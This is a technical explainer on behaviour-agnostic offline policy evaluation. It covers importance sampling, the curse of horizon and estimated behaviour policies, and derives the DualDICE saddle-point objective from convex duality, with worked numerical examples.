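# Behaviour-agnostic offline policy evaluation via convex duality

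## What does it take to evaluate a policy from logs of unknown origin?

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by other rules or people. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects what comes later. It is useful when trying out a new rule is expensive or risky, as in medicine, education and online recommendation. Behaviour-agnostic methods apply when nobody knows who or what made the recorded decisions, or how likely each decision was. One family of these methods, called DICE (distribution correction estimation), uses convex duality, a body of results for rewriting an optimisation problem in an equivalent form that may be easier to solve.

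### Two ways to write the value of a policy

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the environment is in a state sₜ, an agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ and moves to a new state. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution μ₀. The next state is drawn from a transition distribution T(s′|s, a) and the reward has mean R(s, a), and both depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

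The policy under assessment is the target policy. Its value is

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over the trajectories that π would generate. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to one, so the value is on the scale of a single reward: a policy that earns 1 at every step has value 1 whatever γ is.

Two further quantities describe the same policy from opposite ends. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) looks forward. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

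Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)], with s′ from T(·|s, a) and a′ from π(·|s′).

The occupancy d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

It obeys a rule of conservation. The share of time at a pair equals the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in from elsewhere:

d^π(s′, a′) = π(a′|s′) · [(1 − γ)μ₀(s′) + γ · Σ d^π(s, a)T(s′|s, a)], with the sum over all pairs (s, a).

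Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, put the two resulting expressions for the value side by side:

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[Q^π(s₀, a₀)] = Σ d^π(s, a)R(s, a).

The first averages Q over starting states and the target policy's first actions. The second sums the rewards of all state-action pairs, weighting each reward by the pair's occupancy. They agree because both rearrange the same discounted sum, the first by starting point and the second by the pair where each reward arises.

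*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An odd number of states lie on a circle. One action moves the agent a step clockwise for a reward of 1, and the other moves it a step counterclockwise for a reward of 0. Suppose the target policy goes clockwise with probability 0.2 in every state, and γ = 0.9. The expected discounted sum of rewards from any state is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so Q is 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8 for a clockwise step and 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 for a counterclockwise one. Their average under the policy is 2, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives a value of 0.2. The occupancy gives the same value with less calculation, since the policy spends a fifth of its time on steps with reward 1 and the rest on steps with reward 0.

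### Importance sampling and the curse of horizon

Suppose now that the log holds trajectories from a different policy b, the behaviour policy, and that its action probabilities are on record. Importance sampling reweights each trajectory by how much more, or less, likely it would have been under the target policy. For a trajectory of H steps the weight is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1,

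and the estimate from that trajectory is (1 − γ) · w · (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1)). The transition probabilities of the environment appear in both likelihoods and cancel, so nobody has to know them. Averaged over many trajectories, the estimate is correct for the first H steps.

Multiplying the ratios along a trajectory can make the variance of its weight grow exponentially with its length. On the circle, suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability 0.8 and the target policy with probability 0.2. Each clockwise step then contributes a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each counterclockwise step a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Under the behaviour policy, the mean ratio is 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 4 = 1, and the mean squared ratio is 0.8 · 0.0625 + 0.2 · 16 = 3.25. Because the steps are independent here, the mean squares multiply, and the weight of an H-step trajectory has variance 3.25^H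 − 1. That is 2.25 for one step, about 131,000 for ten and about 17 billion for twenty. A typical twenty-step trajectory, with sixteen clockwise moves and four counterclockwise, has a weight of about one seventeen-millionth. Nearly all the data therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on rare trajectories that the log may not contain. The variance grows more slowly when the policies are more alike, but with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it still reaches about five million after a hundred steps.

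Liu and colleagues named this the curse of horizon. Two standard refinements mitigate it. Per-decision importance sampling weights the reward at step t only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias but usually lowers the variance. Neither removes the exponential growth, and Liu and colleagues proved that on the circle the error of the trajectory-wise weighted version also grows exponentially. In some problems every estimator has this exponential dependence in the worst case, so a remedy has to exploit some structure in the problem.

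### One ratio per state

The structure that Liu and colleagues exploited is the occupancy. A reward depends on the current state and action, and it makes no difference by which route the agent arrived. They therefore replaced the product over the trajectory with the weight

w(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s), where w(s) = d^π(s)/d^b(s)

compares how often the two policies visit a state. This weight is the average of all the trajectory weights that pass through the same state and action, and averaging of this kind cannot increase variance. On the circle both policies visit all states equally often in the long run, so w(s) = 1. The weight is then either 0.25 or 4, and its variance stays at 2.25 however long the trajectories are.

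The price is that w(s) is unknown and has to be learned. For rewards averaged over time without discounting, the conservation rule implies that

E[(w(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) − w(s′)) · f(s′)] = 0

for every function f of the next state. In words, the reweighted flow into each state must match the reweighted time spent there. Checking this state by state would require several logged transitions into the same s′, which large or continuous problems rarely supply. The method instead searches for the f that exposes the largest violation and adjusts w to shrink it. If the candidates for f include the target policy's own value function (the expected return from each state), the largest violation also bounds the error in the estimated value.

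Tests on Taxi, a grid world of 2,000 states in which a cab picks up and drops off passengers, supported the theory. As trajectories grew longer, the error of importance sampling rose and that of the state-ratio method fell. With average reward, the state-ratio method did almost as well as running the target policy itself. However, the target and behaviour policies were similar. The target came from 1,000 iterations of a learning algorithm, and the behaviour policy mixed it with the version from iteration 950. This similarity makes the poor results of importance sampling more striking and the good results of the state-ratio method somewhat less impressive.

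The method still needs the behaviour policy's probability b(a|s) for every logged action, because it appears in the denominator of both the learning objective and the final estimate. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) points out that the log must also come from a single policy whose choices depend only on the current state, and that a large gap between π and b makes the one-step ratios π(a|s)/b(a|s) variable enough to disturb the optimisation. The average-reward equation also assumes that next states in the log have the same distribution as current states, which holds for long runs but can fail for a collection of fragments. The discounted version samples transitions according to their position in the trajectory, so the log must record that position.

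### The behaviour-agnostic setting

Many real logs meet none of these requirements. A hospital's records contain the choices of many doctors, none of whom recorded how likely they were to choose a different treatment. A website's log may span a dozen releases of its recommendation software, only some of which explored randomly, without recording which release served each visitor. A robot's data may mix human demonstrations with the output of partly trained controllers.

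The behaviour-agnostic setting, as Nachum and colleagues define it, asks for three things:

- a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′), in which the pairs (s, a) follow some unknown distribution d^D and the environment supplied r and s′;
- a sample of starting states from μ₀;
- a target policy that can be queried, meaning that for any state the evaluator can obtain its action probabilities or draw an action from it.

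The evaluator chooses γ. The transitions need not form complete trajectories or carry labels, and any number of behaviour policies may have produced them. Those policies may have responded to the past as well as the present state. The evaluator does not interact further with the environment, unlike in much of what the literature calls off-policy learning, where an algorithm reuses old data but may still collect more.

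In place of knowledge about b there is a condition on the data, coverage: d^D must be positive wherever d^π is. The value is then

ρ(π) = E[ζ*(s, a) · r], with (s, a, r) from the log and ζ*(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a).

Multiplying by the occupancy ratio ζ* turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy's experience. The formula does not use the action probabilities of any behaviour policy.

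The definition assumes that s′ follows T(·|s, a) for every logged pair, even though it allows the policy that chose the actions to be unknown. An incomplete record of the state can break this assumption. Suppose a doctor chose a drug because the patient looked pale, and the record does not mention pallor. The patients who received the drug then differ from the rest in a way the state leaves out, so the logged outcomes no longer show what the drug would do under another policy.

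### Why not estimate the behaviour policy first?

An obvious alternative is to fit a model of the behaviour policy to the logged actions and use the fitted probabilities in the importance-sampling formula, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests for logs without recorded probabilities. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that fitted probabilities often give a lower error than the true ones.

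A case with a single decision shows why. Suppose the behaviour and target policies both choose between A and B with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the target policy's value is 0.5. By chance, a log of ten decisions contains six As. With the true probabilities, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.6. With the observed frequency of 0.6 in the denominator, each A has weight 0.5/0.6 and the estimate is exactly 0.5, because the fitted policy corrects for the chance excess of As in the log.

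The correction depends on fitting the policy to the same data used in the estimate. In a 4 × 4 grid world, Hanna and colleagues found that a policy fitted to a separate dataset gave worse results than the true one. With neural networks, the fitted policy had lower average error on two simulated robots, but the difference was not statistically significant for one of them. The network that best predicted held-out actions did not always give the best value estimate, which makes it hard to choose a network when the true value is unknown.

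Errors in the fitted policy can also compound. An appendix to *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) works through a binary tree of depth H in which only the leftmost leaf gives a reward of 1. The target policy always goes left, so its true return is 1. The behaviour policy goes left half the time, but the fitted model puts that probability at (1 − δ)/2. A trajectory reaches the leaf with probability (1/2)^H and then receives the weight (2/(1 − δ))^H, so the expected estimate is (1 − δ)^(−H). With δ = 0.05, a fitted probability of 0.475 instead of 0.5, the estimate after 50 steps averages 13 times the true value. The tree is a worst case, but in a simulated navigation task of only 15 steps, average errors of 0.06 in the action probabilities could still throw the value estimate off by more than half. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*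 (2018) likewise reports highly inaccurate estimates from poorly calibrated models, whose predicted probabilities do not match actual frequencies. On medical data, a simple nearest-neighbour model was better calibrated than every parametric model in the comparison.

The most complete theory of when a fitted policy helps is recent. Hanna and colleagues had noticed something odd: letting the fitted policy depend on earlier states and actions reduced the error in large samples, even when the true policy ignored them. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explained this by splitting the mean squared error in two. For n trajectories of horizon T and a fitted policy that looks k steps back, there is a variance term that shrinks like 1/n and never increases with k. There is also a remainder, which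 contains the bias and has a bound proportional to

(k + 1) · C^(2T) / n^(3/2),

where C limits how far the target policy's action probabilities can exceed the fitted ones. With many trajectories the variance dominates and a longer history helps. With few trajectories or a long horizon the remainder may dominate: for C = 1.1 and T = 100, the factor C^(2T) is already about 190 million. This is an upper bound, and actual errors can be far smaller, but the horizon has returned by way of the bias.

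The benefit also varies with the estimator, though it extends to per-decision importance sampling. Doubly robust estimators combine importance ratios with an estimated Q-function and remain correct in the limit if either is right. Their variance falls only when the Q-function is wrong. For estimators that use one ratio per state-action pair, Zhou and colleagues proved that adding history makes the estimates worse, because each added step moves the ratio back towards the product over the whole trajectory.

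This explains why estimated probabilities can work better than true ones, but not how to use a log of unknown origin. The theorems assume independent, complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy whose actions depend only on the current state. Unlabelled transitions from several sources meet none of these conditions. The theorems also require a class of models that contains the behaviour policy or approximates it more closely as data accumulate.

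A stronger version of the alternative avoids trajectory weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, showed that transitions pooled from several policies satisfy the same equations as data from one mixed policy. The mixed policy's probability for an action in a given state is the share of pooled visits to that state in which the action was taken. Their method estimates this policy and then learns state ratios as Liu and colleagues did. It needs neither policy labels nor the number of policies. The fitted probability enters once per transition, which avoids the long product of ratios along a trajectory. In the limit of large samples, state ratios learned with the estimated mixed policy are at least as accurate as those learned with the exact one.

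Chen and colleagues also compared their method with one that learns the state-action ratio directly, without behaviour probabilities. The direct method was more accurate with small samples, but the estimated mixture overtook it as the data grew. The comparison used logs from a single behaviour policy, so it does not show which approach is more accurate on mixed logs. It also did not include DualDICE, whose code was not yet available. The mixture method still assumes that each source had reached its long-run distribution of states, an assumption that short or filtered logs may violate.

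Both approaches estimate the same quantity, ζ*(s, a) = w(s) · π(a|s)/π_mix(a|s), where π_mix is the mixed policy. One fits the action probabilities π_mix(a|s) separately, which leaves a simpler function, w(s), to learn but puts an estimated and possibly tiny probability in the denominator. The other, used by DualDICE, learns ζ* directly as a function of state and action, without modelling the behaviour policy.

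## How does convex duality remove the behaviour policy from the problem?

Learning ζ* directly is difficult because both distributions in the ratio d^π/d^D are unknown. The log contains samples from d^D but none from d^π, because the target policy has not run. The evaluator does know that d^π obeys the conservation rule. Substituting ζ · d^D for d^π in this rule leaves the ratio as the only unknown, and DICE methods estimate the ratio by enforcing the resulting equation, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) explains.

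The equation is hard to use in that form because it sums over everything that leads into a state-action pair, while each logged transition shows one state that came after a pair. Convex duality converts the equation into a form that uses the states that follow each pair.

### Convex conjugates

The convex conjugate of a function f is

f*(y) = max over x of (xy − f(x)).

Geometrically, f*(y) is the greatest height by which a line of slope y through the origin rises above the graph of f. (A star on f marks a conjugate. On ζ* and ν* it marks a solution.)

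If f(x) = x²/2, the bracket is xy − x²/2, and its derivative with respect to x is y − x. The bracket therefore peaks at x = y, where it equals y² − y²/2 = y²/2, so f is its own conjugate.

If f is convex and satisfies mild continuity conditions, conjugating twice gives back the original function:

f(x) = max over y of (xy − f*(y)).

The derivative of f* at y is the x that attains the maximum, so the derivatives of f and f* are inverses of each other.

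The derivation needs two more conjugates, one of which is for a constraint. Requiring x = b is equivalent to adding to the objective a function δ_b(x) that is 0 at x = b and infinite everywhere else. The conjugate of δ_b is the maximum of xy − δ_b(x) over x. The maximum occurs at x = b, so the conjugate is the linear function b·y. Taking conjugates replaces a hard constraint with a linear term.

The other belongs to an f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

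D_f(d‖d^D) = E[f(d(s, a)/d^D(s, a))], with (s, a) from d^D.

The conjugate of D_f(d‖d^D) at y is the maximum of Σ d(s, a)y(s, a) − D_f(d‖d^D) over d. If we write d = ζ · d^D, this expression becomes the average of ζy − f(ζ) over the data. Choosing the best ζ separately at each pair then gives E[f*(y(s, a))], with (s, a) drawn from d^D. We can therefore estimate the conjugate by averaging over logged data. This simple form depends on letting d be any real-valued function. Nachum and Dai point out that if d must be a probability distribution, the conjugate can be harder to work out. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, it becomes the logarithm of the average of exp(y(s, a)).

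### Fenchel-Rockafellar duality

Let F and G be convex functions with the same continuity conditions, and let A be a matrix with transpose Aᵀ. Fenchel-Rockafellar duality states that

min over x of [F(x) + G(Ax)] = max over y of [−F*(−Aᵀy) − G*(y)].

The proof replaces G(Ax) with its double conjugate, the maximum over y of y · Ax − G*(y). It then swaps the minimum over x with the maximum over y. The terms containing x are F(x) + Aᵀy · x, and their minimum is −F*(−Aᵀy) by the definition of a conjugate.

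Nachum and Dai state informally that the swap requires the problem on the left to be feasible, meaning that some x makes its objective finite. A standard precise version also requires the problem to stay feasible when Ax shifts slightly in any direction. Without such a condition, the right side can be smaller than the left, but never larger.

For example, the problem of minimising x²/2 subject to 2x = 3 has only one feasible point, x = 1.5, so the minimum is 1.125. Here F(x) = x²/2, A = 2 and G = δ₃, so the dual problem is to maximise −2y² − 3y with no constraint on y. The maximum is also 1.125, at y = −0.75. By the theorem, when F* is differentiable, we can recover the original solution x as the derivative of F* at −Aᵀy, which here is −2 · (−0.75) = 1.5.

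Policy evaluation will have the same form, with constraints that allow only one solution and a quadratic objective that makes the dual easy to solve.

### Policy evaluation as a pair of linear programs

A linear program optimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints. To write policy evaluation this way, let P stand for averaging over what follows a pair under the target policy:

(PQ)(s, a) = E[Q(s′, a′)], with s′ from T(·|s, a) and a′ from π(·|s′).

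The program over Q is then

minimise (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)]
subject to Q(s, a) ≥ R(s, a) + γ(PQ)(s, a) for every pair.

The constraint is the Bellman equation with ≥ in place of the equals sign. Each time the inequality is substituted into its own right-hand side, it gains another discounted reward, and the remaining term shrinks towards zero. Any Q that satisfies the constraint is therefore at least as large as Q^π everywhere. *AlgaeDICE* (Nachum, Dai and colleagues, 2019), which extends the approach from evaluating policies to improving them, uses this argument to show that the minimum is ρ(π).

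A two-state example makes each step easy to check. In state A, the action "go" leads to state B and "wait" stays in A. State B is absorbing because its only action, "stay", leads back to B. Every episode starts in A, the target policy always chooses "go", and γ = 0.5. The rewards for go, wait and stay are 0, 0.3 and 1, and their shares of the log are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The constraint at (B, stay) is Q ≥ 1 + 0.5Q, so Q must be at least 2. At (A, go), Q must therefore be at least 0.5 · 2 = 1. The objective is 0.5 · Q(A, go), so its minimum is 0.5, which is the value of the target policy. At (A, wait), Q must be at least 0.3 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.8, but a larger value doesn't change the objective because the target policy never waits, so the program determines Q only at pairs that the target policy reaches.

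Every linear program has a dual with one variable for each constraint, here a weight d(s, a) ≥ 0 for each pair. Multiplying the constraints by these weights and adding them up gives

Σ d(s, a)[Q(s, a) − γ(PQ)(s, a)] ≥ Σ d(s, a)R(s, a).

If d obeys the conservation rule, the left side equals (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] for every Q. The right side is then a lower bound on the minimum, and the dual program looks for the highest such bound:

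maximise Σ d(s, a)R(s, a) over d ≥ 0
subject to the conservation rule at every pair (the flow constraints).

Its solution is the occupancy d^π and its maximum is ρ(π). The two programs thus reproduce the two expressions for the value.

### Changing the objective without moving the solution

The dual program has one equation and one unknown for each pair. In matrix form, its constraints are

(I − γPᵀ)d = (1 − γ)μ₀π,

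where I is the identity matrix and μ₀π is the distribution of the first state and action. Because γ < 1, the matrix on the left is invertible, and the only solution is

d = (1 − γ) · [μ₀π + γPᵀμ₀π + γ²(Pᵀ)²μ₀π + …].

Each application of Pᵀ moves the distribution one step forward in time, so this series is the definition of d^π.

In the example, the equation for (A, wait) gives d = 0, since the target policy never waits. The equation for (A, go) gives d = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5. For (B, stay), the equation is d = 0.5 · (0.5 + d), which also gives d = 0.5. This calculation doesn't use the rewards.

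With only one feasible d, the objective has nothing to choose between. Nachum and Dai therefore replace it with one whose dual is more convenient:

maximise −D_f(d‖d^D), subject to the same flow constraints.

The occupancy d^π is still the only candidate, so the answer stays the same even though the new objective favours occupancies close to the data. When the policy can vary, as in policy optimisation, the change does affect the answer. The evaluator brings the rewards back at the end, computing ρ(π) = E[ζ*(s, a) · r] from the log.

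### An unconstrained problem whose residual is the ratio

This constrained problem has the form that Fenchel-Rockafellar duality requires. F is the divergence D_f(·‖d^D), A is the matrix I − γPᵀ, and G is the function that enforces Ad = (1 − γ)μ₀π. Suppose for simplicity that every state-action pair appears in the log. The condition for duality then holds because A is invertible, so the constraints have a solution for any right-hand side.

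The ingredients of the dual follow from the conjugates above:

- the conjugate of F is an average of f* over the data;
- the conjugate of G is (1 − γ) · E[y(s₀, a₀)], an average over starting states and the target policy's first actions;
- the transpose of A is I − γP.

Set ν = −y and choose f(x) = x²/2. The dual problem is then to minimise

J(ν) = ½ · E[(ν(s, a) − γ(Pν)(s, a))²] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

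over all functions ν of state and action, where the first average is over (s, a) from d^D. This is the DualDICE objective. The flow constraints have gone, leaving a linear term in their place. The transposition has also replaced Pᵀ, which collects flow from every predecessor of a pair, with P, which averages over what comes next. A logged transition is a sample of what comes next.

The recovery rule now gives d^π(s, a) as d^D(s, a) multiplied by ν*(s, a) − γ(Pν*)(s, a). Dividing by d^D gives the central result:

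ν*(s, a) − γ(Pν*)(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a) = ζ*(s, a).

The left side is a Bellman residual, the gap between the two sides of a Bellman equation, with the reward set to zero. Ordinary value-learning methods try to reduce such residuals to zero, but here the residuals at the optimum are the quantity of interest. The squared term alone would lead to ν = 0, but the second term favours high values of ν at the start, and the solution balances the two.

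ν* is therefore the value function the target policy would have if the reward at each step were ζ*. It is not an estimate of Q^π and does not depend on the real rewards, so the same fitted ratio can evaluate the policy under several reward functions.

Nachum and Dai write the dual in terms of a function Q that equals −ν when f(x) = x²/2, so their residual is γPQ − Q. Like ν, their Q is not the usual value function.

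The minimisation can be done by hand in the example. Write g, w and b for the values of ν at (A, go), (A, wait) and (B, stay). Then

J = ½ · [0.4(g − 0.5b)² + 0.4(w − 0.5g)² + 0.2(b − 0.5b)²] − 0.5g.

The variable w appears only in the second square, so the best choice is w = 0.5g, which makes that square zero. Setting the derivatives with respect to b and g to zero then gives b = 4g/3 and g − 0.5b = 1.25, so g = 3.75.

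| Pair | Reward | Data share d^D | Occupancy d^π | ν* | Residual, equal to ζ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, go) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| (A, wait) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.875 | 0 |
| (B, stay) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The estimated value is 0.4 · 1.25 · 0 + 0.4 · 0 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 2.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is correct. The unweighted average reward in the log is 0.32. This average includes the reward for waiting, which the target policy never does, and gives too little weight to time spent in B. The minimum of J is −0.9375, which equals −D_f(d^π‖d^D), as duality implies.

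### DualDICE's own derivation

Nachum and colleagues originally reached this objective by a more elementary route. For numbers m > 0 and n ≥ 0, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Applying this to every pair, with m = d^D(s, a) and n = d^π(s, a), shows that the ratio ζ* minimises

½ · E[x(s, a)²] − E[x(s, a)],

where the first average is over d^D and the second over d^π. Existing methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions use similar objectives, but they require samples from both distributions. Here there are no samples from d^π.

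DualDICE removes the second average with a change of variables. It replaces x with a function ν that satisfies

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ(Pν)(s, a).

Such a ν exists for every bounded x: it is the expected discounted sum of x along the target policy's path. Now write the average over d^π as a sum over time steps:

E[x(s, a)] = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · E[ν(sₜ, aₜ)] − (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ · E[ν(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

The second sum repeats the first from t = 1 onwards, so everything cancels except the t = 0 term, (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]. This term requires only starting states and actions drawn from the target policy. Substituting it gives J(ν).

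This derivation never mentions Fenchel-Rockafellar duality, but Nachum and Dai showed that it takes the same step. The cancellation over time is equivalent to

Σ d^π · (ν − γPν) = Σ ν · (d^π − γPᵀd^π) = (1 − γ) · Σ ν · μ₀π.

The first equality moves P from one factor to the other by transposing it, and the second applies the conservation rule. Fenchel-Rockafellar duality does the same transposition when it turns A into Aᵀ. The elementary derivation is easier to check, while the duality derivation shows which parts of the construction could be different, such as the objective on d.

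### The double-sampling problem

J(ν) is still hard to estimate from the log because it squares an expression containing (Pν)(s, a), which is an average over all possible next states. The log usually contains only one next state for each visit to a state-action pair, and in a continuous state space the same pair may never occur twice.

The obvious shortcut is to square the residual computed from the one logged next state. Suppose a pair leads with equal probability to a state where ν is 0 or one where ν is 10. Let γ = 0.5 and let ν at the pair itself be 2.5. The average next value is 5, so the true residual is 2.5 − 0.5 · 5 = 0. The sampled residual, however, is either 2.5 or −2.5, and its square is 6.25 both times. In general,

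average squared sampled residual = (true residual)² + γ² · variance of ν(s′, a′).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the corresponding result for the soft Bellman operator, which replaces the average over next actions with a smoothed maximum. Because the variance depends on the function being optimised, minimising the sampled squares favours functions that vary little between possible next states. This distorts the residuals that should equal the ratio, and more data of the same kind does not remove the bias.

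Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would solve the problem, because the product of their sampled residuals equals the square of the true residual on average. The need for a second sample is why the problem is called double sampling. A simulator that can return to any chosen state could supply that sample, but *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes that logged data cannot. Randomness in the next action is less of a problem, since the evaluator can query the target policy as often as needed.

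How much the bias matters depends on how random the environment is. The bias disappears when both the next state and the target policy's action are certain, as in the three-pair example. In the AlgaeDICE paper, Nachum and colleagues used the single-sample square for their tests on simulated robots, citing earlier work that had found no significant practical effect in those tasks. That finding is weak evidence that the bias would be small in a hospital, where similar patients can respond very differently to the same treatment.

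The square causes a further difficulty even after the evaluator has found ν*. To get the ratio at a pair, the evaluator must compute ν* − γPν*, which again requires the average over next states. One logged next state gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

### A second conjugate gives the saddle point

The remedy comes from Dai, He and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Conditional Distributions via Dual Embeddings*. They studied the general problem of minimising a convex loss around an average when only one sample is available for each average. Since x²/2 is its own conjugate,

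x²/2 = max over ζ of (xζ − ζ²/2).

The right side is linear in x. If x is the true residual, we can replace it with a residual computed from one sampled next state, because the sampled residual has the correct average and the expression no longer squares it. However, we must now maximise over ζ at every pair.

Those separate maximisations can become one. Choosing the best number at each pair and then averaging gives the same result as choosing the best function ζ(s, a) for the average, provided that the function may take any value at any pair. Dai and colleagues call this the interchangeability principle. It turns the DualDICE problem into

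min over ν, max over ζ of
E[ζ(s, a) · (ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) − ζ(s, a)²/2] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)],

where (s, a, s′) comes from the log, s₀ from the starting distribution, and a′ and a₀ from the target policy. This is a saddle-point problem: it minimises over one function while maximising over another. One logged transition, one starting state and two actions from the target policy are enough for an unbiased estimate of the objective and its gradients.

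Dai and colleagues showed that this reduces the number of samples needed. Under their assumptions, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ when each inner average is replaced with an average of several samples. For ε = 0.01, that is ten thousand samples instead of a hundred million, up to constant factors.

In their setting, the extra function helps estimate the gap inside the loss, but in DualDICE that gap is itself the quantity to be estimated. For any ν, the best ζ is the residual ν − γPν, which at the solution equals the occupancy ratio. The second conjugate therefore solves both difficulties, because the evaluator can read the ratio directly from ζ without computing another average over next states.

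The objective also makes sense when read in the other direction, with ζ as the main unknown. It is linear in ν and concave in ζ, so under mild conditions the order of the minimum and maximum does not matter. Fix ζ and collect the terms that multiply each value of ν. In the three-pair example they are:

- for ν(A, go): 0.4ζ(A, go) − 0.2ζ(A, wait) − 0.5;
- for ν(A, wait): 0.4ζ(A, wait);
- for ν(B, stay): 0.1ζ(B, stay) − 0.2ζ(A, go).

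If any of these were not zero, a large positive or negative value of ν could make the objective arbitrarily low. The best ζ must therefore make all three zero, which gives ζ(A, wait) = 0, ζ(A, go) = 1.25 and ζ(B, stay) = 2.5. These conditions are the flow constraints, with ζ · d^D in place of d. ν can be read as the critic, the function that detects violations of the equations the ratio must satisfy.

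The same reasoning explains why the square is only one of many possible choices. Nachum and colleagues allow other convex penalties f on the residual, provided that the derivative of f can take every value that the ratio might have. In the saddle-point objective, f*(ζ) then replaces ζ²/2. The ratio stays the same, since the flow constraints alone determine it, but ν* changes. With f(x) = ⅔|x|^(3/2), for instance, the residual is the square of the ratio. In the example, ν* becomes 7.8125, 3.90625 and 12.5, while ζ* is still 1.25, 0 and 2.5. The choice of f can nevertheless affect how easy the problem is to solve numerically. (Nachum and Dai use the letter f for the divergence on d, so their f is the conjugate of this penalty.)

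These results hold when ν and ζ can be any functions. In large problems, they must come from a restricted family, such as neural networks. The saddle-point problem is then generally no longer convex in the parameters of ν, and an optimiser may fail to find the solution.

### Where the behaviour policy went

Each term of the objective uses only inputs that the behaviour-agnostic setting provides:

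| Term | Source of its inputs |
|---|---|
| ζ(s, a) · ν(s, a) | s and a from the log |
| −γ · ζ(s, a) · ν(s′, a′) | s, a and s′ from the log; a′ from the target policy |
| −ζ(s, a)²/2 | s and a from the log |
| −(1 − γ) · ν(s₀, a₀) | s₀ from the sample of starting states; a₀ from the target policy |
| ζ(s, a) · r, in the final estimate | s, a and r from the log |

No term contains a behaviour probability b(a|s). The evaluator must be able to draw new actions from the target policy, but does not need that policy's probability for the logged action.

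The behaviour policies still influence the result through d^D, which depends on how often they chose each action. Importance sampling divides by their action probabilities, so it requires them as input. DualDICE performs the division implicitly by minimising ½mx² − nx, whose minimum is at x = n/m, where m is the pair's share of the data. Averaging over the log weights each pair by m automatically, because common pairs appear more often than rare ones.

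This works only because ν is a function of both state and action. Given the state and action, the next state depends only on the environment, not on how the action was chosen, and the evaluator draws the next action a′ from the target policy. If ν depended only on the state, its residual would compare ν(s) with the average of ν(s′) after an action by the target policy. The logged next states followed actions by the behaviour policy, so each would need the weight π(a|s)/b(a|s) to correct the mismatch. Nachum and colleagues therefore needed the behaviour policy's probabilities on the Taxi task, where they fitted a state-only version of DualDICE for a closer comparison with the earlier state-ratio method.

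## How is the saddle-point problem solved, and how well did the first estimator do?

In the three-pair example, ν and ζ are short lists of numbers, and the saddle point can be found with a little algebra. A robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so no list can hold a separate number for every state-action pair. DualDICE therefore represents ν and ζ by two neural networks and trains them on random batches from the log, one to minimize the objective and the other to maximize it.

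### The training loop

Nachum and colleagues choose a convex penalty f with conjugate f* and then repeat five steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the log and a batch of starting states s₀.
2. Ask the target policy for an action a′ in each s′ and an action a₀ in each s₀.
3. Compute the batch average of (ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) · ζ(s, a) − f*(ζ(s, a)) − (1 − γ) · ν(s₀, a₀).
4. Move the parameters of ν a small step in the direction that lowers this average.
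5. Move the parameters of ζ a small step in the direction that raises it.

When training ends, the estimate of ρ(π) is the average of ζ(s, a) · r over the log.

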